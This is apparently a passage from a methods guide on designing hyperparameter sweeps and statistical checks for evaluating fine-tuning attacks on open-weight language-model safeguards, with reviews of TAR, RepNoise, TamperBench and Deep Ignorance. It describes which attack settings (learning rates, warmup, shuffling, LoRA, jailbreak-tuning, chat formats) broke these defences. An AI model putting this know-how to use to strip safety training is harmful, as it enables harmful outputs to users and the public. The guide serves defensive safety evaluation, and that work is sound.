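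How much early stopping helps seems to depend on the model. In *Efficient Hyperparameter Optimization for LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026), BOHB averaged 71.8% on four tests with Llama-3.1 8B, compared with 64.8% for random search. With Qwen-2.5 7B, BOHB averaged 78.1% and random search 77.6%, and BOHB was three points worse on one of the four tests. *Rethinking Bayesian Optimization for Co-Optimizing LLM Training Configurations* (2026) reports that Bayesian methods that mix partial and full runs did poorly in its fine-tuning experiments. The paper attributes this to the methods' statistical model, which often couldn't capture how partial results relate to final ones.

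Predicting each run's final result may work better than ranking runs by their current scores. *Scaling with Collapse* (2025) did this in pretraining by matching partial loss curves to a reference curve from smaller models. It could choose settings after 10% to 30% of training with almost no harm to the final result. A fine-tuning team would need its own reference curves, which take full runs to produce.

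For a small sweep, stopping the weak runs once, at about a quarter of full length, looks reasonable on this evidence. Training 24 settings for 256 steps and continuing the best six to 1,024 takes 10,752 steps, 56% fewer than 24 full runs. It also needs only 30 evaluations.

### Pruning on the quantity in the claim

All of these tests measured how well models learned a task or answered questions. A safety team wants to know which settings make a model harmful, and the runs with the lowest loss may not produce the most harmful models.

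Mahadik and colleagues found that validation loss can be a poor guide even to ordinary quality. They scored each choice of settings from zero for the best available to one for the worst. Choosing the lowest validation loss gave an average score of 0.62 on chat quality, and at the smallest model size it picked the worst setting. This is partly because DPO's loss depends on β, which controls how closely the model stays to its starting point, so losses at different values of β aren't comparable. But even among runs with the same β, the correlation between loss rankings and overall quality rankings ranged from −0.67 to 0.67 across model sizes.

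Loss was a better guide in O'Neill and colleagues' ordinary fine-tuning. Among like-for-like runs, its correlation with graded quality was between −0.38 and −0.88, where −1 would mean that lower loss always went with better answers. So a proxy that works for one kind of training can fail for another, or for a different measure of the same models. In Mahadik and colleagues' tests, a 4-billion-parameter model did better on chat with a learning rate of 4e-7, but better on knowledge, reasoning and instruction-following with 2e-6.

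ALTO also stops runs that overfit, which it detects from a growing gap between validation loss and training loss. This suits a team that wants the best model for a task, but in a safety sweep it could remove the most informative runs, because O'Neill and colleagues saw the largest drops in instruction-following well after validation loss had reached its minimum. Stopping runs whose training and validation losses both keep rising is less risky, provided the team saves and tests an earlier checkpoint.

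Even harmfulness scores can mislead if the team measures them too early. Suppose a defence delays harm for 300 steps but doesn't prevent it. At step 128, all 24 attacks on the defended model score near zero, so their ranking is mostly noise. The team then drops 12 of them almost at random and could easily lose the ones that would have succeeded. Delayed harm is a realistic worry because Ustaomeroglu and Qu saw misalignment return gradually in longer runs.

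Before relying on an early score or a proxy, the team can train about six settings from across the range to full length. It evaluates them at the planned cutoff and again at the end, then checks whether it would have kept the runs that produced the most harmful final models. One check is weak evidence, because even a random ranking would put the eventual winner in the top half 50% of the time. The team should therefore repeat the check for each model. A defence may change how quickly harm appears, so a proxy that works on the undefended model may not work on the defended one.

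The team can also train a few randomly chosen dropped runs to full length. If seven of 21 dropped runs would have beaten the reported winner, finishing two chosen at random has a 57% chance of including at least one of those seven. If the early scores can't separate the runs at all, training fewer settings to the end is better.

### Refining every condition by the same rule

A search that refines one condition more than another can produce a difference by itself. Suppose a team compares LoRA with PiSSA on Gemma at a batch size of 64, using a half-decade grid that starts at 1.1e-5. PiSSA's lead then depends on which method gets the two extra rates around its best point:

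| Refined method | LoRA, best (%) | PiSSA, best (%) | PiSSA's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 19.83 | 20.59 | 0.76 |
| PiSSA only | 19.83 | 20.68 | 0.85 |
| LoRA only | 20.46 | 20.59 | 0.13 |
| Both | 20.46 | 20.68 | 0.22 |

PiSSA's developers would probably be more interested in refining PiSSA than the method they compare it with, and this unequal refinement could make PiSSA's reported lead almost four times as large as it would be with equal refinement. The method with more runs also has more chances of a lucky score.

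In a test of a defence, the bias comes from searching harder for a successful attack on the undefended model than on the defended one. This can happen without bad intent. Developers may stop looking after an attack on the defended model fails, because that is the result they hoped for, but if an attack on the undefended model fails, they suspect a bad learning rate and try again.

A team can prevent this by writing down its refinement rule before it sees any results. For a comparison of two models, the rule could be:

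1. Both models get the same coarse grid, training length and number of seeds.
2. If a model's most harmful usable result is at the end of the grid, add up to two half-decade rates beyond that end.
3. Add the two halfway rates around each model's most harmful usable result, even if the coarse results already look convincing.
4. Add further rates only if the parabola predicts a gain larger than the standard deviation between seeds.
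5. Use any remaining runs for repeats, divided equally between the models.

One model may still get more runs than the other if its peak is at the end of the grid. A reader can use the written rule to check that the results triggered those extra runs and that the other model would have received them in the same case.

If the team also stops runs early, it should rank the attacks on each model separately. In a combined ranking by harmfulness, the undefended model's runs would take most of the top places. Few attacks on the defended model would then run to full length, and the defence would look strong partly because the team had stopped testing it. Keeping the best six of 24 runs for each model avoids this. The team should also publish the score of each stopped run and the step at which it stopped, so that critics can see which attacks were cut short.

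## How many random seeds and test prompts to use

A team that plans to use its leftover runs for repeats has to decide how many it needs. Two copies of a model trained at the same setting with different seeds will comply with different shares of harmful requests. Some of that gap comes from training, because a new data order leads to different weights. Some also comes from sampling, because a model usually picks each token at random from its predicted probabilities, so it may refuse a request once and comply the next time.

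Repeating a run doesn't measure the variation that comes from the choice of prompts. Both copies of the model answer the same prompts, and another equally reasonable set might have given both a higher score.

More seeds average out random differences between training runs, and more prompts average out luck in the choice of prompts. More answers to the same prompts average out only the randomness in how the model answers them.

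### Differences between training runs

*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) measured how much harmfulness varies between seeds. The team fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B-v0.3 on Dolly and Alpaca, two general instruction datasets from which earlier researchers had removed safety-related examples. Each dataset had 14,624 examples. They trained with LoRA at a learning rate of 2e-5 for five passes, saved a checkpoint after each pass, and repeated every run with five seeds. Including some control runs, this produced 150 checkpoints. Each checkpoint answered 440 harmful requests from the SORRY-Bench benchmark, and its harmfulness score is the share of requests it complied with, as classified by a judge model.

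Fine-tuning raised harmfulness substantially for both models on both datasets, so a single seed would have been enough to show the direction of the effect, but its size was less certain. In the most extreme case, the Llama model scored from 0.73 to 0.82 after four passes over Dolly, depending on the seed.

Using only one seed might also have reversed a smaller conclusion. The fine-tuned Llama models were more harmful on average at a temperature of 0.7 than at zero, but the ranges for the two temperatures overlapped a lot. (Temperature controls the randomness of the answers, and at zero the model always picks the most likely token.)

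Two runs can also have similar averages but fail on different prompts. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) started with 75 models with 1 billion parameters each, three pretrained on each of 25 datasets. They gave each one the same safety training twice, with different seeds, which produced 150 models. They then had every model answer each of 3,212 adversarial prompts 20 times and compared how often each prompt got past the model's refusals.

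These rates had a correlation of 0.984 across prompts when two models differed only in the seed of their safety training. The correlation fell to 0.811 when the models came from different pretraining runs on the same data, and to 0.779 when the pretraining data also differed. Testing a defence on one released model, even with many fine-tuning seeds, therefore reveals little about how models from other pretraining runs would fail.

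Even with a correlation of 0.984, results can differ on single prompts. Of the prompts that succeeded at least 90% of the time on one model, 75% did so on a copy with a new safety-training seed, and 61% did so on a model with a new pretraining run. The most successful attack method was the same for 67% of model pairs that shared a pretraining run, but for only 27% of pairs that shared just the data. Claims about a particular prompt or attack therefore need more repeats than claims about an average.

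The safety-training seed mattered more for a model's average failure rate. It explained 19% of the variance, compared with 32% for the pretraining run and 49% for the data.

### Differences between answers

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) tested four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters on 876 harmful prompts, without training them further. Each model answered each prompt 20 times, using five sampling seeds at each of four temperatures. A judge model labelled every answer as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the prompts received more than one label.

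Some of the flips came from answers near the border between refusal and partial help. With only two labels, the average share of prompts that flipped fell from 24.9% to 17.8% or 11.4%, depending on whether partial help counted as compliance. Across five answers per prompt, the share was 5% to 12% at a temperature of 0 and 13% to 24% at a temperature of 1.

Larsen recommends at least three answers per prompt, and more at high temperatures. This makes sense for judging each prompt individually, but a sweep usually averages over hundreds of prompts, so many of the changes in verdict between repeated answers cancel out.

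*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, unless the lower temperature is the one of interest. At temperature zero, a model might always comply with a request it otherwise complies with 60% of the time, and never comply with one it otherwise complies with 40% of the time. The answers to each prompt become more consistent, but compliance rates differ more between prompts, and the average rate can change too.

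The judge also adds noise. For one of Larsen's models, 154 prompts each produced five identical answers at temperature zero, yet the judge gave mixed labels on nine of those prompts. Consistent bias in the judge is a bigger problem because repeats don't correct it. Chang and colleagues' main judge put the average failure rate at 0.528, but a check of its labels lowered the estimate to 0.278. A team should compare a sample of the judge's labels with human labels before running more seeds.

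### What extra runs, prompts and answers gain

Suppose a team trains $R$ runs at one setting, tests them all on the same $P$ prompts, and collects $K$ answers per prompt from each run. The variance of the average score is roughly

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{run}}}{R} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{prompt}}}{P} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{answer}}}{R\,P\,K}$$

The square root of this is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured average and the true one. Adding runs shrinks the first and third terms, adding prompts shrinks the second and third, and adding answers shrinks only the third. The formula leaves out a smaller term, which arises because runs differ in which prompts they fail on. Adding either runs or prompts shrinks that term.

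Fraser and colleagues' extreme case gives a rough value for the run variation. The range of five draws from a normal distribution averages 2.33 standard deviations, so a range of 0.09 suggests a standard deviation of about 0.039. For the other two terms, Miller works out an example in which prompts are spread evenly from those the model always gets right to those it never does. The variance is then 1/12 between prompts and 1/6 between answers. Starting from one run and 440 prompts, the team could collect five times as many answers in three ways:

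| Runs | Prompts | Answers per prompt | Total answers | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 440 | 1 | 440 | 0.046 |
| 1 | 440 | 5 | 2,200 | 0.042 |
| 1 | 2,200 | 1 | 2,200 | 0.040 |
| 5 | 440 | 1 | 2,200 | 0.024 |

Using five runs nearly halves the error, while collecting more answers from the same run barely changes it. For a fixed number of answers from one run, using new prompts is slightly better than repeating old ones.

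Answers from the same run are all affected by the same random variation in training, so the 2,200 answers in the last row aren't independent. Treating them as independent would give a standard error of about 0.011, less than half the true value.

### Runs per condition

The usual formula for comparing two averages, given in *Statistical primer*, a guide for medical researchers, needs only two inputs. One is the standard deviation $\sigma$ of a single run's measured score, and the other is the smallest difference $\Delta$ that the team wants to detect:

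$$n = \frac{2\,(1.960 + 0.842)^2\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2} \approx \frac{15.7\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

Here $n$ is the number of runs per condition. The 1.960 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5% in a two-sided test, and the 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. With $\sigma$ = 0.039 and $\Delta$ = 0.05, the formula gives 9.6, so each condition needs about ten runs. Detecting a difference half as large, 0.025, would take four times as many.

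The formula assumes that the team already knows the standard deviation. In practice it has to estimate it from the same few runs, and a *t*-test allows for this by demanding stronger evidence. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* recommends the exact *t*-test calculation for fewer than about 30 observations per group, which covers nearly every fine-tuning sweep. This table shows the smallest difference that each number of runs can detect with 80% power when the standard deviation is 0.039:

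| Runs per condition | Simple formula | Exact *t*-test |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 0.089 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 0.069 | 0.079 |
| 10 | 0.049 | 0.052 |
| 20 | 0.035 | 0.035 |

For a difference of 0.05, the exact number of runs is 11, not 10. With two runs per condition, the formula is off by a factor of two.

An error in the standard deviation matters more, because the number of runs depends on its square. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, learned this while fine-tuning a 36-billion-parameter model to reason in Greek. They had been interpreting small differences in accuracy between training recipes for several weeks when they repeated one recipe with three seeds and got 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. The gap between the best and worst seed was larger than any effect they had found from changing the data or recipe.

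Their estimate of the standard deviation was 4.4 points, but with only three runs, its 95% confidence interval went from 2.3 to 27.7. They calculated that detecting their largest effect, 6.3 points, with 90% power would take about 11 seeds per recipe, and detecting an effect of 3.2 points would take about 40, both more than they could run.

The standard deviation of 0.039 is also uncertain, and it's probably too high for a typical setting because it comes from the widest of at least 20 ranges, one for each combination of model, dataset and number of passes. If all 20 were independent and had the same standard deviation, the widest range would be about four standard deviations, which puts the standard deviation near 0.022. Chang and colleagues' results imply roughly 0.02 across seeds of their safety training, though that training was quite different. At 0.022, five runs per condition would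 be enough to detect a difference of 0.05. A team with no measurements of its own could plan for five to 11 runs per condition.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos's scores also don't look like draws from a bell curve, since two were nearly equal and one was far below. If one run in three fails like this, three seeds have a 30% chance of including no failures. A team should therefore plot every run, even when it reports an average.

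Some measures of the same runs can vary much more across seeds than others. In the Greek experiment, the share of answers that ignored the requested format ranged from 3% to 41% across the three seeds, but all three models reasoned in Greek essentially every time. A team should therefore estimate $\sigma$ for the specific quantity it is making a claim about. Variance can also differ between conditions. If a defended model refuses almost everything, its scores may vary less than those of an undefended one. The formula then becomes $7.85\,(\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2)/\Delta^2$, with one variance for each condition.

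### What pairing gains

Pairing means comparing the two conditions under matched circumstances and analysing the differences. The simplest way is to give both models the same prompts. Prompts that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other, so subtracting one model's score from the other's removes much of the noise from the choice of prompts.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) shows how much pairing and averaging can help when comparing two finished models on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. Without pairing, and with one answer per problem, two models that solve about half the problems must differ by about 11 points for the result to be statistically significant. Pairing alone reduces this to 8 points, and pairing plus averaging over many answers per problem reduces it to between 2 and 4. These figures exclude variation between training seeds, so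 they apply to comparisons of two particular models, not two training methods.

A team can also pair runs by seed, training both conditions with seed 1, then both with seed 2, and so on. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) highly recommends this. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the two conditions' scores across seeds, the number of pairs needed is

$$n \approx \frac{15.7\,\sigma^2\,(1-\rho)}{\Delta^2}$$

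At $\rho$ = 0.5, the earlier example needs about five pairs by this formula, or seven by the exact test, instead of 11 runs per condition. At $\rho$ = 0, the exact test needs 12 pairs, one more than without pairing, because pairing leaves less information for estimating the variance.

It isn't clear how large $\rho$ is in fine-tuning. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance* (2025) found benefits in an economic simulation, but only where outcomes with the same seed were positively correlated. But when Chang and colleagues repeated one pretraining run twice with its original seed, the resulting models' failures were only slightly more correlated across prompts than those of models trained with different seeds (0.844 compared with 0.814). Small numerical differences between GPU computations were enough to make the runs diverge. Fine-tuning runs are far shorter, so the seed may matter more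 in them. Reusing seeds takes no extra compute, so a team may as well do it and check the correlation afterwards.

### Answers per run

Each answer takes compute that could go towards another run. Let a run cost $c_{\text{run}}$ before evaluation and each answer cost $c_{\text{answer}}$. If a run gives $m$ answers, each to a different prompt drawn for that run, the variance of an average over $R$ runs and the total cost are

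$$\text{variance} = \frac{1}{R}\left(\sigma^2_{\text{run}} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{answer}}}{m}\right), \qquad \text{cost} = R\,(c_{\text{run}} + m\,c_{\text{answer}})$$

Here $\sigma^2_{\text{answer}}$ includes the differences between prompts. Multiplying the two expressions cancels $R$. Only two terms of the product depend on $m$, namely $m\,\sigma^2_{\text{run}}\,c_{\text{answer}}$, which grows with $m$, and $\sigma^2_{\text{answer}}\,c_{\text{run}}/m$, which shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives

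$$m = \sqrt{\frac{c_{\text{run}}}{c_{\text{answer}}} \times \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{answer}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{run}}}}$$

If generating and grading an answer takes two seconds, the 490-second training run from earlier takes 245 times as long. In Miller's example, the two variances add up to 0.25, which is about 164 times the run variance of 0.039². The best number of answers is the square root of 245 × 164, or about 200.

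| Answers per run | Minutes per run | Standard deviation of one run's score | Runs per condition to detect 0.05 | Hours per condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 9.8 | 0.081 | 41 | 6.7 |
| 200 | 14.8 | 0.053 | 18 | 4.5 |
| 440 | 22.8 | 0.046 | 14 | 5.3 |
| 1,000 | 41.5 | 0.042 | 12 | 8.3 |

These numbers of runs come from the simple formula. They are higher than the earlier ten because each run now draws its own prompts, which makes scores vary more. For the same precision, 440 answers per run would take only about a fifth more time than the best number, but 1,000 would take nearly twice as long. If training took ten times as long, the best number of answers per run would rise by a factor of about 3.2, to roughly 630.

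### When every run shares the same prompts

Most teams test every run on one fixed benchmark. The runs' scores then look more consistent than they would if each run were tested on different prompts, because an easy or hard set of prompts shifts them all in the same direction. Wang points out that rerunning training with new seeds on a fixed set of questions can't measure the uncertainty that comes from the choice of questions.

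Sharing prompts is harmless if the claim is only about that benchmark. For a claim about harmful requests in general, the number of prompts limits how much extra seeds can reduce the standard error. Suppose the amount by which a defence lowers the compliance rate has a standard deviation of 0.3 across prompts. On 200 shared prompts, this variation alone gives the measured difference a standard error of 0.3/√200, or 0.021. Detecting a difference of 0.05 with 80% power requires a total standard error of at most 0.018, so the team would need at least 283 prompts even with unlimited seeds.

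Psychologists have the same problem when all their participants respond to the same items. *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models* describes calculations that treat both participants and items as random samples, each with its own variance. The same calculations can be used with training runs as the participants and prompts as the items.

A team with a large pool of prompts can avoid most of the problem by drawing a new random set of 200 for each seed and using that set for both conditions. This keeps the benefit of pairing and averages over many more prompts, while each run still generates only 200 answers. A pool of only 440 prompts would still limit the precision.

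### Selection bias and confirmation runs

The calculations so far assume that the team chose the setting before seeing any results. But after a sweep, teams usually report the best of many settings, and the best score is partly luck. If all the settings are equally good and their scores have independent, normally distributed noise, the highest score exceeds the true average by about 1.2 standard deviations on average with five settings, 1.5 with ten and 2.2 with 40.

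If every setting has the same true harmfulness and is run once, with a standard deviation of 0.039, the highest score will exceed the true value by an average of 0.045 for five settings, 0.060 for ten and 0.084 for 40. Suppose a team attacks an undefended model at 40 settings and a defended one at five, and the true harmfulness is 0.50 at every setting. If the team reports the highest score for each model, it can expect about 0.58 for the undefended model and 0.55 for the defended one, so the defence seems to help even though it has no effect.

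These values are upper limits for noise of this kind. If one setting is much better than the rest, it would win without luck, so its score has almost no bias. Averaging two seeds per setting shrinks the bias by a factor of about 1.4.

Confirmation runs remove the bias if the team trains the chosen setting again with new seeds and reports the average of only the new runs. Including the original run would bring some of the bias back. In the example with 40 settings, the average of that run and five new ones would be about 0.514 instead of 0.50. Confirming three settings and reporting the highest of their averages also introduces bias again, because the team is still selecting the best result. With five new runs per setting, this adds about 0.015 when the three are equally good.

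A setting may have won the sweep partly because it suited the sweep's prompts, and new seeds don't remove that luck, so it's better to keep some prompts back for the confirmation runs. Chang and colleagues similarly split a model's answers in half. They used one half to find the prompts on which the model failed most often, and the other half to measure its failure rate on those prompts.

A confirmed average describes a typical run at the chosen setting, which may not be what matters for an attack. *We need to talk about random seeds* (2022) distinguishes comparing the best models that two methods can produce from comparing the whole range of models they produce. An attacker can train with ten seeds and keep the most harmful model. That model's extra harm is real to the extent that it persists when the team retests the same weights with new prompts and answers.

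The 19-combination grid described earlier uses 38 of the team's 48 runs to test two models with one seed per combination. The other ten would allow five confirmation runs per model. With a standard deviation of 0.039, five runs per model are enough to detect a difference of about 0.08 between the two chosen settings.

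## What different safety claims require of a sweep

That split of 38 grid runs and ten confirmation runs suits a comparison of two models. A team that only wants to show that one recipe damages a model could use far fewer runs, while 48 may be too few to support the claim that no recipe does. The claim also determines which score the team should use to choose a setting, because the setting that teaches a task best may not do the most damage.

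### An effect at one setting

To show that a recipe has an effect, a team needs enough repeats to rule out luck and a few nearby settings to see how much the effect depends on exact values. If the effect appears at a learning rate of 1e-4 and 500 steps, the team could try 3e-5 and 3e-4 at 500 steps, then 250 and 1,000 steps at 1e-4. One run at each of these nearby settings is enough if the effect is much larger than the variation between seeds. If the effect vanishes at 3e-5, the team should say that the effect depends on the learning rate.

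Claiming that a recipe does no harm takes more repeats than claiming that it does. One harmful model shows that the recipe can remove a safeguard, but a harmless model may come from a recipe that removes it only in some runs. If an attack works in 30% of runs, a single run has a 70% chance of missing it, and five runs have a 17% chance of all missing it.

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, reran attacks on RepNoise and TAR. RepNoise trains a model to turn its internal representations of harmful text into noise. Its developers had attacked it at learning rates between 3e-5 and 8e-5, and reported that it still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. But the developers' code never shuffled the data and always picked the most likely token, so repeated runs gave the same result.

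Qi and colleagues kept the same model, code and hyperparameters, turned on shuffling, and ran each attack five times. At learning rates of 6e-5 and 8e-5, the most harmful of the five runs was almost as harmful as an attacked model with no defence.

The results for TAR were similar. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced this defence, which simulates fine-tuning attacks during safety training so that real ones will fail. It mainly aimed to keep a model from answering questions in WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. On the biology questions, the defended model scored about 25%, which is what guessing would give. Qi and colleagues reran three of the original attacks. Two had reportedly recovered no accuracy, and the third had raised it to about 45%. With five seeds, all three attacks raised accuracy above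 60% at least once, close to the model's accuracy before TAR.

For both defences, the results in the original papers fell within the range of the new runs. Those results were real, but each was a single draw from a wide distribution.

TAR's code also had a bug that could have undermined repeat runs. It turned on shuffling, but a later step could put the examples back into a fixed order or replace the user's seed with a default. Five runs with different seeds might then have trained on the same examples in the same order. Before using compute on repeats, a team should check that the first batch differs between seeds.

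The training software is part of the setting too. When Qi and colleagues attacked RepNoise with a widely used trainer instead of its developers' code, the attacks succeeded more often and more consistently. One difference was that the developers' code also computed the loss on the prompt and on padding, the filler tokens that make all the examples in a batch the same length.

### Which score should choose the setting

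People who fine-tune a model for ordinary work usually choose the settings that do best on their task. A study of accidental side effects should therefore pick the setting with the best validation score and measure harm there. It should also report harm at the other settings in the task basin, since users won't all choose the same setting and safety can vary a lot among them.

Someone who deliberately tampers with a model wants it to give harmful answers and still be capable enough for those answers to be useful. A study of tampering should therefore choose the most harmful run among those that keep most of the model's ability. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) picked the full fine-tuning run with the highest harm score for Qwen3-8B, without limiting capability loss. The model's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning with ten options per question, fell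 from 59% to 18% in that run.

| Subject of the claim | Choose the setting with | Report |
|---|---|---|
| Side effects of ordinary fine-tuning | The best validation score on the task | Harm at that setting and across the task basin |
| Deliberate tampering | The most harm within a capability limit | Harm and capability in new runs |
| A defence with settings of its own | The least harm after an attack, within a capability limit | Harm after tuning the attack again |

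In their main results, Hossain and colleagues allowed MMLU-Pro accuracy to drop by at most 10% of its starting value, for example from 45% to 40.5%. They measured it on 560 questions, which gives a standard error of about 2.1 points at that level. The allowed drop is only about two standard errors, so a run near the limit can pass or fail by chance. Asking the same questions before and after the attack removes some of this noise. The problem is worse for a weaker model that starts at 18%, where the allowed drop is 1.8 points and the standard error is 1.6. A team can reduce the noise by testing the runs near the limit on more questions.

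Hossain and colleagues applied the limit on capability loss only after the search had finished. The search optimized for harm alone, so it may have used many trials on settings that ruined the model. A search that also penalized capability loss might have found more harmful runs within the limit.

They also chose the most harmful run when they fine-tuned on harmless text. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, for example, had an average harm score of 0.35 out of 1 after this training. That is close to the worst accidental harm within the search range. An ordinary user who tunes for a task might see much less harm, or possibly more if the task favours a high learning rate, as in the *DataRx* experiments.

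### Tuning the attack again for each model

A comparison needs the same tuning rule for every condition, which is different from using the same settings. Suppose that an attack on an undefended and a defended model gives these harm scores:

| Learning rate | Undefended | Defended |
|---|---|---|
| 3e-5 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| 1e-4 | 0.80 | 0.35 |
| 3e-4 | 0.60 | 0.10 |

If the team tunes the attack on the undefended model, it picks a learning rate of 1e-4, and the defence appears to lower harm by 0.45. If it tunes the attack separately for each model, the harm scores are 0.80 for the undefended model and 0.70 for the defended one, a difference of only 0.10. Most of the apparent protection came from using a learning rate that didn't suit the defended model.

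Something like this seems to have happened with TAR. Qi and colleagues plotted the training loss during attacks on the defended model and saw it spike in the first few steps, when the gradients were extremely large. They suspect that these early updates damaged the model, which would explain why the attacks failed. When they used a longer warmup followed by cosine decay, with the same peak learning rate, the spike mostly disappeared and the attack recovered the restricted knowledge much more consistently. Someone who tuned the attack on an undefended model would have little reason to try this, because that model may train well with a short warmup.

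The rule should fix the ranges, the number of trials, the score to maximize, and the capability limit, so that only the chosen settings differ between models.

Comparing two defences adds another problem, because defences have hyperparameters too. Hossain and colleagues re-implemented seven defences and mostly used the defaults from the original papers, but some worked badly. SDD had little effect at its published learning rate of 5e-7, so they raised the rate to 2e-5. CTRL badly damaged the model with its published 50 passes over the data, so they reduced the number of passes to five. A ranking of defences at their default settings may therefore partly reflect how well those defaults suit the new models.

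### TamperBench

Hossain and colleagues applied one search rule to 21 open-weight models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Sixteen were ordinary Llama, Qwen and Mistral models, and the other five were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had released with defences built in. They tampered with each model in nine ways:

- full fine-tuning and LoRA on harmful examples
- full fine-tuning and LoRA on harmless text
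- fine-tuning on harmful examples translated into French
- three kinds of jailbreak-tuning, which combines harmful examples with wording meant to get past a model's refusals
- an embedding attack, which leaves the weights alone and optimizes extra inputs to the model.

They ran a 40-trial Bayesian search on each model for every attack except the embedding attack, for a total of 21 × 8 × 40 = 6,720 trials. The embedding attack needed seven to eight times as much compute per run, so they used one published configuration for all models. Its results are therefore not directly comparable with the others, and its relatively low scores on 7- and 8-billion-parameter models may partly reflect the lack of tuning.

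The search covered learning rates from 1e-6 to 1e-3, six training lengths from 16 to 1,024 steps, constant and cosine schedules, three prompt formats and, for LoRA, four ranks. This is a wide space for 40 trials. Dividing the learning rates into six half-decade slices gives 36 combinations of slice and length, and each combination has a 32% chance of going untested in 40 random trials. A Bayesian search would probably leave more gaps.

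StrongREJECT scored the harm of each answer from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. For every one of the 21 models, including the defended ones, at least one attack averaged above 0.74 while staying within the capability limit. One kind of jailbreak-tuning was the most harmful attack on 14 models, with a mean score of 0.84 across all 21. Ordinary fine-tuning on harmful examples averaged 0.82 with full fine-tuning and 0.81 with LoRA.

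Among the five released defences, TAR had the lowest worst-case score, 0.12 below the undefended model's 0.88. But its MMLU-Pro accuracy before any attack was about 18%, against about 45% for the undefended model. Part of that gap came from answers that didn't give an option letter, but a more lenient grader raised TAR's accuracy only to 24%. Another defence, CRL, reduced harm after training on harmless text from 0.35 to 0.26, but the average after malicious attacks was 0.85 with or without it.

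They also applied the seven re-implemented defences to three 8-billion-parameter models and ran the same searches on the 21 resulting models. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, four of the defences left the average score after malicious attacks within 0.04 of the undefended model's. CTRL and another defence, T-Vaccine, cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro accuracy to between 7% and 9%, but the attacked models still averaged 0.70 or more. The re-implemented TAR lowered the average from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had no effect on the other two models.

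The choice of judge affected how strong TAR appeared. With a second version of the StrongREJECT judge, the released TAR model scored an average of 0.41 after malicious attacks, compared with 0.76 for the undefended model. The loss of general ability remains a serious drawback, but these results suggest that TAR changes how the attacked model responds to harmful requests.

Hossain and colleagues don't report rerunning the selected settings with new seeds, so their maximum scores include some selection bias. This hardly matters for the main finding, because every model's worst score would still be above 0.6 even if the bias were as large as 0.1. It matters more for small differences, such as the one between the worst-case scores of the post-trained (0.85) and base (0.89) versions of Qwen3-4B. All models got the same number of trials, which makes a systematic bias toward either version less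 likely, but either score could have been a few hundredths higher or lower by chance. Confirmation runs would help show whether the difference is real.

A smaller experiment in the same paper consisted of 70 trials of a LoRA attack with 64 harmful examples, and the best trials scored around 0.63. Adding two other optimizers to the search didn't improve on that, but using 3,000 examples raised the best scores to around 0.7. This suggests that a search with many optimizers and a single small dataset would mostly vary something that hardly matters. A team with a limited budget could use a few pilot runs to find out which choices make an attack stronger, then vary those in the main search.

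### When the claim covers every setting

A claim that no setting breaks a safeguard can only hold for the settings someone has searched. The TAR paper limited its claim this way, calling the method robust under the red-teaming it considered. That evaluation included 28 attacks and runs of up to 5,000 steps, but according to Qi and colleagues, 20 of the attacks used the same dataset, with changes to settings such as the learning rate, optimizer, schedule and batch size.

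The paper's main table also averaged over all 28 attacks. The two that used LoRA both largely broke the defence, which the paper reported but didn't emphasize. The average hides this because it includes 26 other attacks. If those 26 left accuracy at 25% and the two LoRA attacks raised it to 60%, the average would be 27.5%, and a reader could easily conclude that the defence had worked. For a worst-case claim, a team should report the most successful attack as its main result.

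A search can also measure success too narrowly. Qi and colleagues gave an early version of the TAR model the same WMDP questions in Llama 3's usual chat format. They also read the answer from its full reply instead of comparing the probabilities of the four answer letters. Accuracy rose from near chance to above 45% without further fine-tuning. A later version of the model no longer had this weakness but had become oversensitive to harmless biology questions.

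In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) used much longer attacks to test a safeguard applied during pretraining. They removed text related to biological threats from the pretraining data and trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on the rest. They then tried to teach the missing knowledge back with up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of biology text. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models with existing safeguards added after pretraining.

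In an appendix, O'Brien and colleagues compare these attacks with those in ten earlier papers and report that theirs used the most steps, the most distinct examples and the highest product of steps and batch size. They also write that other researchers can consistently undo existing techniques within several hundred steps or fewer. According to a review cited by Hossain and colleagues, papers that propose defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, but when other researchers attack the same kinds of defences, the best last for only several hundred.

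Step counts alone say little about how thorough an evaluation is, as these four show:

| Evaluation | Longest attack | Learning rates | Runs per setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zloczower and colleagues | 3,375 steps | Three, from 1e-5 to 1e-4 | 1 |
| Qi and colleagues, on TAR | 1,000 steps | 2e-5 only | 5 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 1,024 steps | Searched from 1e-6 to 1e-3 | 1 |
| O'Brien and colleagues | About 10,000 steps | 2e-5 only | 2 |

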